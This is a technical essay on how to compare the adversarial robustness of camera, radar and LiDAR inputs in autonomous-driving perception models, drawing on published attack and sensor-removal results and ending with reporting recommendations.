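Comparisons of two models under the same attack are the easiest to defend. Under the weakest vertical motion blur that Zhou and colleagues tested, the RADIANT detector lost 20% of its mAP and CRN lost 14%. The blur was the same for both models, so CRN is more robust to it.

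Showing that one of a model's sensors is weaker than the other is much harder, because the tester can't tell from the break-even rate whether a real attacker falls above or below it.

When a tester compares a camera-only model with a camera-LiDAR fusion model, both face the same camera budget ε, but only the fusion model also faces a LiDAR attack, with a budget γ in metres. The fusion model usually scores higher when γ is zero, and its score falls as γ grows. The tester can therefore report the γ at which the two models score the same, without converting metres into intensity levels.

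### The camera-radar study

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. It gives far less detail than LiDAR. *CRN* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced one of the models in the study, reports that a radar frame in nuScenes typically has about 180 times fewer points than a LiDAR frame.

Zhou and colleagues tested five models. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to whatever each pixel shows. For these three, the score is the mean absolute error in distance, so a lower score is better.

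The eight camera attacks were three ordinary blurs, four kinds of motion blur, and LensAttack, which simulates an extra lens in front of the camera. The three radar attacks changed the measured distances by 50% to 200%, added ghost points that increased the total by 10% to 50%, or removed 30% to 70% of the points. Each attack had three strength levels.

Zhou and colleagues use low, moderate and high settings to compare different types of camera attack, because the same parameter doesn't set the strength of all of them. Kernel size, the width in pixels of the patch that a blur mixes together, sets the strength of most of the blurs, while focal length sets the strength of LensAttack, so a kernel size of 15 isn't equivalent to a focal length of 15.

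The comparison between sensors is less careful. With Gaussian blur at a kernel size of 75, CRN's mAP fell from 0.473 to 0.353, a loss of 25%. With a 200% error in radar distances, it fell from 0.575 to 0.530, a loss of 8%. Both settings are labeled "high", but they may not be equally strong. At a kernel size of 15, Gaussian blur caused a loss of only 7%, slightly less than the loss from the radar error.

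The two clean scores also differ so much that CRN scored higher with a 200% radar error than it did undamaged in the camera tests. Dokgoz, Doruk and Ates (2026), in *RLG-TPV*, ran the released CRN code on the nuScenes validation set and got 0.4725 mAP and 0.5617 NDS, which match the clean scores in the camera tests. Kim and colleagues reported 0.575 mAP for a larger version of CRN on the separate nuScenes test set, which matches the clean score in the radar tests. The camera and radar results therefore probably come from two different networks and two different sets of scenes. Expressing each loss as a percentage of its own clean score helps, but it doesn't remove the differences between the networks.

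The same problem affects most of the other models. RADIANT's clean mAP is 0.363 in the camera tests and 0.380 in the radar tests. This 0.017 gap is larger than the 0.015 it lost to the harshest radar attack. Only Cam&mmWave has the same clean scores in both sets of tests.

Zhou and colleagues also altered images from the front camera only, although nuScenes has six cameras. This may explain why the damage levels off. At full strength, five of the eight camera attacks left CRN with an mAP of 0.353 or 0.354, and seven of the eight left RADIANT between 0.270 and 0.272. Both results are about 25% below the model's clean score. By that point the front image may be useless, and the remaining score may come from the other five cameras. An attack on all six cameras would probably do much more damage, so attacking only one may make the camera look stronger than it is.

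### The dominance test

One sensor can be so much weaker than another that no reasonable conversion rate would change the ranking. To check for this, a tester compares the mildest attack on the supposedly weaker sensor with the harshest plausible attack on the other. If the mildest attack does more damage, then

damage to camera at its smallest budget > damage to radar at its largest budget

As long as increasing the budget never reduces the damage, every camera attack in the tested range then does more damage than every radar attack in its range. The camera attack therefore does more damage under any conversion rate that pairs budgets from the two ranges, so the tester doesn't have to choose a rate.

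The ranges still need justification. A blur with a kernel size of 1 changes nothing, so the camera would fail the test if the range started there. The smallest camera budget should be one the attacker could certainly manage, and the largest radar budget should be one the attacker couldn't exceed.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the mildest camera attack for all five models is the lowest setting of bilateral blur, which smooths surfaces but tends to preserve edges. The harshest radar attack for all five is a 200% distance error. The table shows the change in mAP for the detectors and in mean absolute error for the depth models, relative to the clean score in the same set of tests.

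| Model | Score | Mildest camera attack | Harshest radar attack | Camera weaker at every setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | mAP | −6.9% | −3.9% | Yes |
| CRN | mAP | −6.1% | −7.8% | No |
| Cam&mmWave | Error | +49.8% | +13.3% | Yes |
| DORN | Error | +22.8% | +16.8% | Yes |
| RC-PDA | Error | +14.1% | +20.9% | No |

The ranking holds for three of the five models. Cam&mmWave is the most convincing case because its gap is large and its clean scores match. DORN's gap is small enough that the difference between its two clean scores could matter.

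Whether both models fail depends partly on which attacks are plausible. If a 200% error means adding twice the true distance, a car 20 m away appears to be 60 m away, which a tester might reasonably exclude. If the largest distance error allowed is 100%, the harshest radar attack raises RC-PDA's error by only 4.8%, and the model passes. However, Zhou and colleagues list a second set of camera results for RC-PDA, in which the mildest blur raises its error by 4.4%, and on those figures the model still narrowly fails. CRN fails with or without that limit, because adding 50% more radar points as ghosts lowers its mAP by 6.6%, more than the mildest blur does.

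CRN may be more sensitive to radar errors because it uses radar twice. As Kim and colleagues explain, it first uses radar points to help place image features at the right distance, then combines the radar and camera features. A wrong radar distance can therefore put correct image features in the wrong place.

The comparison is clearer when motion blur is the only camera attack considered. Earlier researchers had shown that sound can disturb a camera's stabiliser and cause this blur. For all five models, each of the four motion blurs does more damage than the radar errors in the study, even at the lowest tested strength. CRN loses 14% of its mAP under the mildest of these blurs and 7.8% under the harshest radar attack.

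### Why weak radar attacks matter more

None of the attacks in the study were optimised against a model, so an attacker who knew the model could do more damage at the same strength, as with the weak searches discussed earlier. This limitation matters more for the radar than for the camera.

A better camera attack would only widen the gap in the three models that passed. To show that the camera is weaker, a tester needs to know that the camera attack does at least a certain amount of damage, which an unoptimised attack can show. The tester also needs to know that no plausible radar attack does more than a certain amount, and an unoptimised attack can't establish that.

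The radar attacks appear to have been far from the worst case. Adding ghost points equal to 10% of the original count slightly improved both detectors, raising CRN's mAP from 0.575 to 0.582 and RADIANT's from 0.380 to 0.386. The percentage also limits only the number of ghosts, and their positions may matter more.

Zhou and colleagues' own explanation supports this. Many of these detectors first propose objects from the image and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal, often giving doubtful ones a low weight. Most badly placed ghosts therefore never reach the final prediction. An attacker who knew about this filter could put ghosts next to real cars, where they would be more likely to get through. By this account, the finding is about how current models use radar rather than about radar itself. A model that gave radar more weight could reverse the ranking, and Cui and colleagues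 did find opposite rankings for two camera-LiDAR models.

### Removing a sensor

A tester can avoid budgets by removing all of a sensor's data and measuring how much the score falls. Complete removal means the same thing for every sensor, so there are no intensity levels, metres or percentages to choose.

Kim and colleagues tested CRN by dividing the data into six views and removing one, three or all six of them from one sensor at a time. CRN's average precision for cars was 68.8 with nothing removed.

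| Views removed | Camera data removed | Radar data removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4 | 64.3 |
| 3 | 48.9 | 57.0 |
| 6 | 12.8 | 43.8 |

CRN depends on its cameras more than on its radar. Losing all the camera data lowers its score by 56.0 points, compared with 25.0 for losing all the radar data. This agrees in direction with Zhou and colleagues' results. The rows for one and three views treat one view of camera data as equal to one view of radar data, but the last row doesn't need that conversion because all of a sensor's data is lost.

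The result also depends on whether the model has learned to work without the sensor. A model that loses a sensor can do worse than one that never had it. Without radar, CRN scored 43.8, while the camera-only detector BEVDepth scored 49.4 in the same tests. Without cameras, CRN scored 12.8, while a radar-only detector scored 30.6. Dokgoz and colleagues instead retrained their camera-radar model without radar, which lowered its mAP by 35.5%. Retraining measures how much useful information the sensor adds, whereas the CRN tests measure how well a finished model works after losing a sensor.

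### When false data are worse than none

An attacker can do more harm by falsifying a sensor's data than by removing the sensor. If the camera image is missing, a model may fall back on LiDAR, but it may still base its output on a misleading image.

Published scores for BEVFusion show how large the difference can be. In Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), *Fusion Is Not Enough*, a study of camera attacks on fusion models, a table of published results gives the version of BEVFusion from MIT an mAP of 66.4 with both sensors, 57.6 with LiDAR only and 33.3 with cameras only. Zhu and colleagues attacked the camera images of the same design with ten-step PGD and left the LiDAR data unchanged:

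| ε (levels) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion's mAP | 68.5 | 62.8 | 57.3 | 44.1 | 30.7 | 19.1 | 11.6 | 7.5 |

At ε = 0.2, the attacked fusion model scores about the same as the LiDAR-only version. At ε = 0.5, it scores 13.5 points lower. At ε = 1, it scores lower than the camera-only version, even though its LiDAR data are intact. By ε = 8, its score has fallen nearly to zero.

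The LiDAR-only score comes from a model trained without cameras. The fusion model with its cameras switched off might score lower. The clean fusion scores also differ by 2.1 points, so the near tie at ε = 0.2 means little. Neither difference is likely to explain a fall to 7.5. When Zhu and colleagues masked three of the six cameras, the fusion models were only slightly affected, which suggests that missing images harm BEVFusion's performance much less than adversarial ones.

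Ordinary image corruption does little harm to BEVFusion too. Zhu and colleagues applied twelve common corruptions, including noise, blur and compression, and the model's lowest mAP was 61.9, under zoom blur. Under motion blur it was 66.6. A tester who used only blurs like these, as Zhou and colleagues did on the camera-radar models, would have found little weakness in BEVFusion's camera input. An optimised change of half an intensity level, which few people would notice, does several times as much damage as zoom blur.

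Removing sensors can rank their importance differently from attacking them. Training BEVFusion without LiDAR lowers its score by 33.1 points, and training it without cameras lowers it by 8.8, so LiDAR is clearly the more important sensor by this measure. But a camera attack at ε = 1 lowers the score by 37.8 points, more than training without LiDAR does.

Cheng and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between how little the cameras contribute and how much an attack on them can reduce accuracy in a second model called BEVFusion, from Peking University. Its published mAP is 67.9 with both sensors and 64.9 with LiDAR only, so the cameras add 3 points. Yet a printed pattern on the road, added digitally to the camera images, cut its mAP from 82.4 to 35.3 on the scenes they selected. The same kind of attack also hurt the MIT version but changed the mAP of four other fusion models by less than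 2%.

The removal score is still worth reporting because it helps identify models that ignore a sensor. It also shows how well a car could perform if it detected an attack and ignored the affected sensor, which is one of the defences Zhou and colleagues propose. If a model scores lower than this under attack, it would do better without the sensor while the attack lasts.

### Whether extra sensors increase vulnerability

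Yang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that extra sensors "introduce new channels for adversarial attacks and hence increase vulnerability". They compared DAL, the camera-LiDAR detector in their simulated driving tests, with the camera-only detectors BEVDet and BEVDet4D. BEVDet uses only the current images, while BEVDet4D also uses information from an earlier frame.

| Model | Data attacked | mAP, cars | mAP, pedestrians |
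|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | None | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| BEVDet | All camera data | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BEVDet4D | Latest camera frame only | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| BEVDet4D | All camera data | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DAL | All camera data | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| DAL | All camera data and LiDAR | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the attacker changes every input, all three models score zero, so this result can't show that the fusion model is more vulnerable. Any difference in vulnerability would appear only at smaller perturbation budgets.

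The other rows suggest the opposite. When the attacker reaches all the camera data, the camera-only models score zero but DAL still finds some objects. BEVDet4D also keeps part of its score when the attacker misses the earlier frame. In these tests, an extra input helped whenever the attacker didn't reach it. Yang and colleagues also say that extra inputs can make a model more robust.

The claim is true in the narrower sense that adding LiDAR creates a new way to attack the model. An attacker with only a laser can harm a camera-LiDAR model but can't affect a camera-only one. For the car to be worse off, though, the LiDAR attack would have to push the camera-LiDAR model's score below the camera-only model's. The results don't show whether this happens because they don't include a score for the LiDAR attack alone.

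In Zhu and colleagues' results, a PGD attack on the cameras at ε = 1 leaves BEVFusion with an mAP of 30.7 and the camera-only BEVFormer with 1.6. A simultaneous LiDAR attack would have to remove another 29 points before BEVFusion was no better than BEVFormer. Finding the γ at which that happens would directly test the claim that fusion increases vulnerability.

The answer also depends on how vulnerability is measured. At ε = 1, the fusion model BEVFusion loses slightly more mAP than BEVFormer (37.8 points versus 35.4) but a much smaller share of its clean score (55% versus 96%). The remaining score is the most relevant to safety, because a car has to find the road users around it with whatever accuracy is left, and BEVFusion's remaining score is far higher.

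### What a paper should report

For readers to check a ranking of sensors, a paper should report:

- each budget in the sensor's own unit, with the norm and the part of the data that the attack may change, such as one camera out of six
- a clean score for each test, from the same network and the same scenes as the attacked score
- scores at several budgets for each sensor, and the break-even rate if the ranking reverses within the tested range
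- the reasons for thinking that an attacker could manage the smallest budget on the weaker sensor and couldn't exceed the largest budget on the other
- the most damaging result from several attacks on each sensor, including at least one optimised against the model
- the score with each sensor removed, and whether the testers retrained the model without it
- for joint attacks, the score when the attacker changes each sensor's data alone at the same budget
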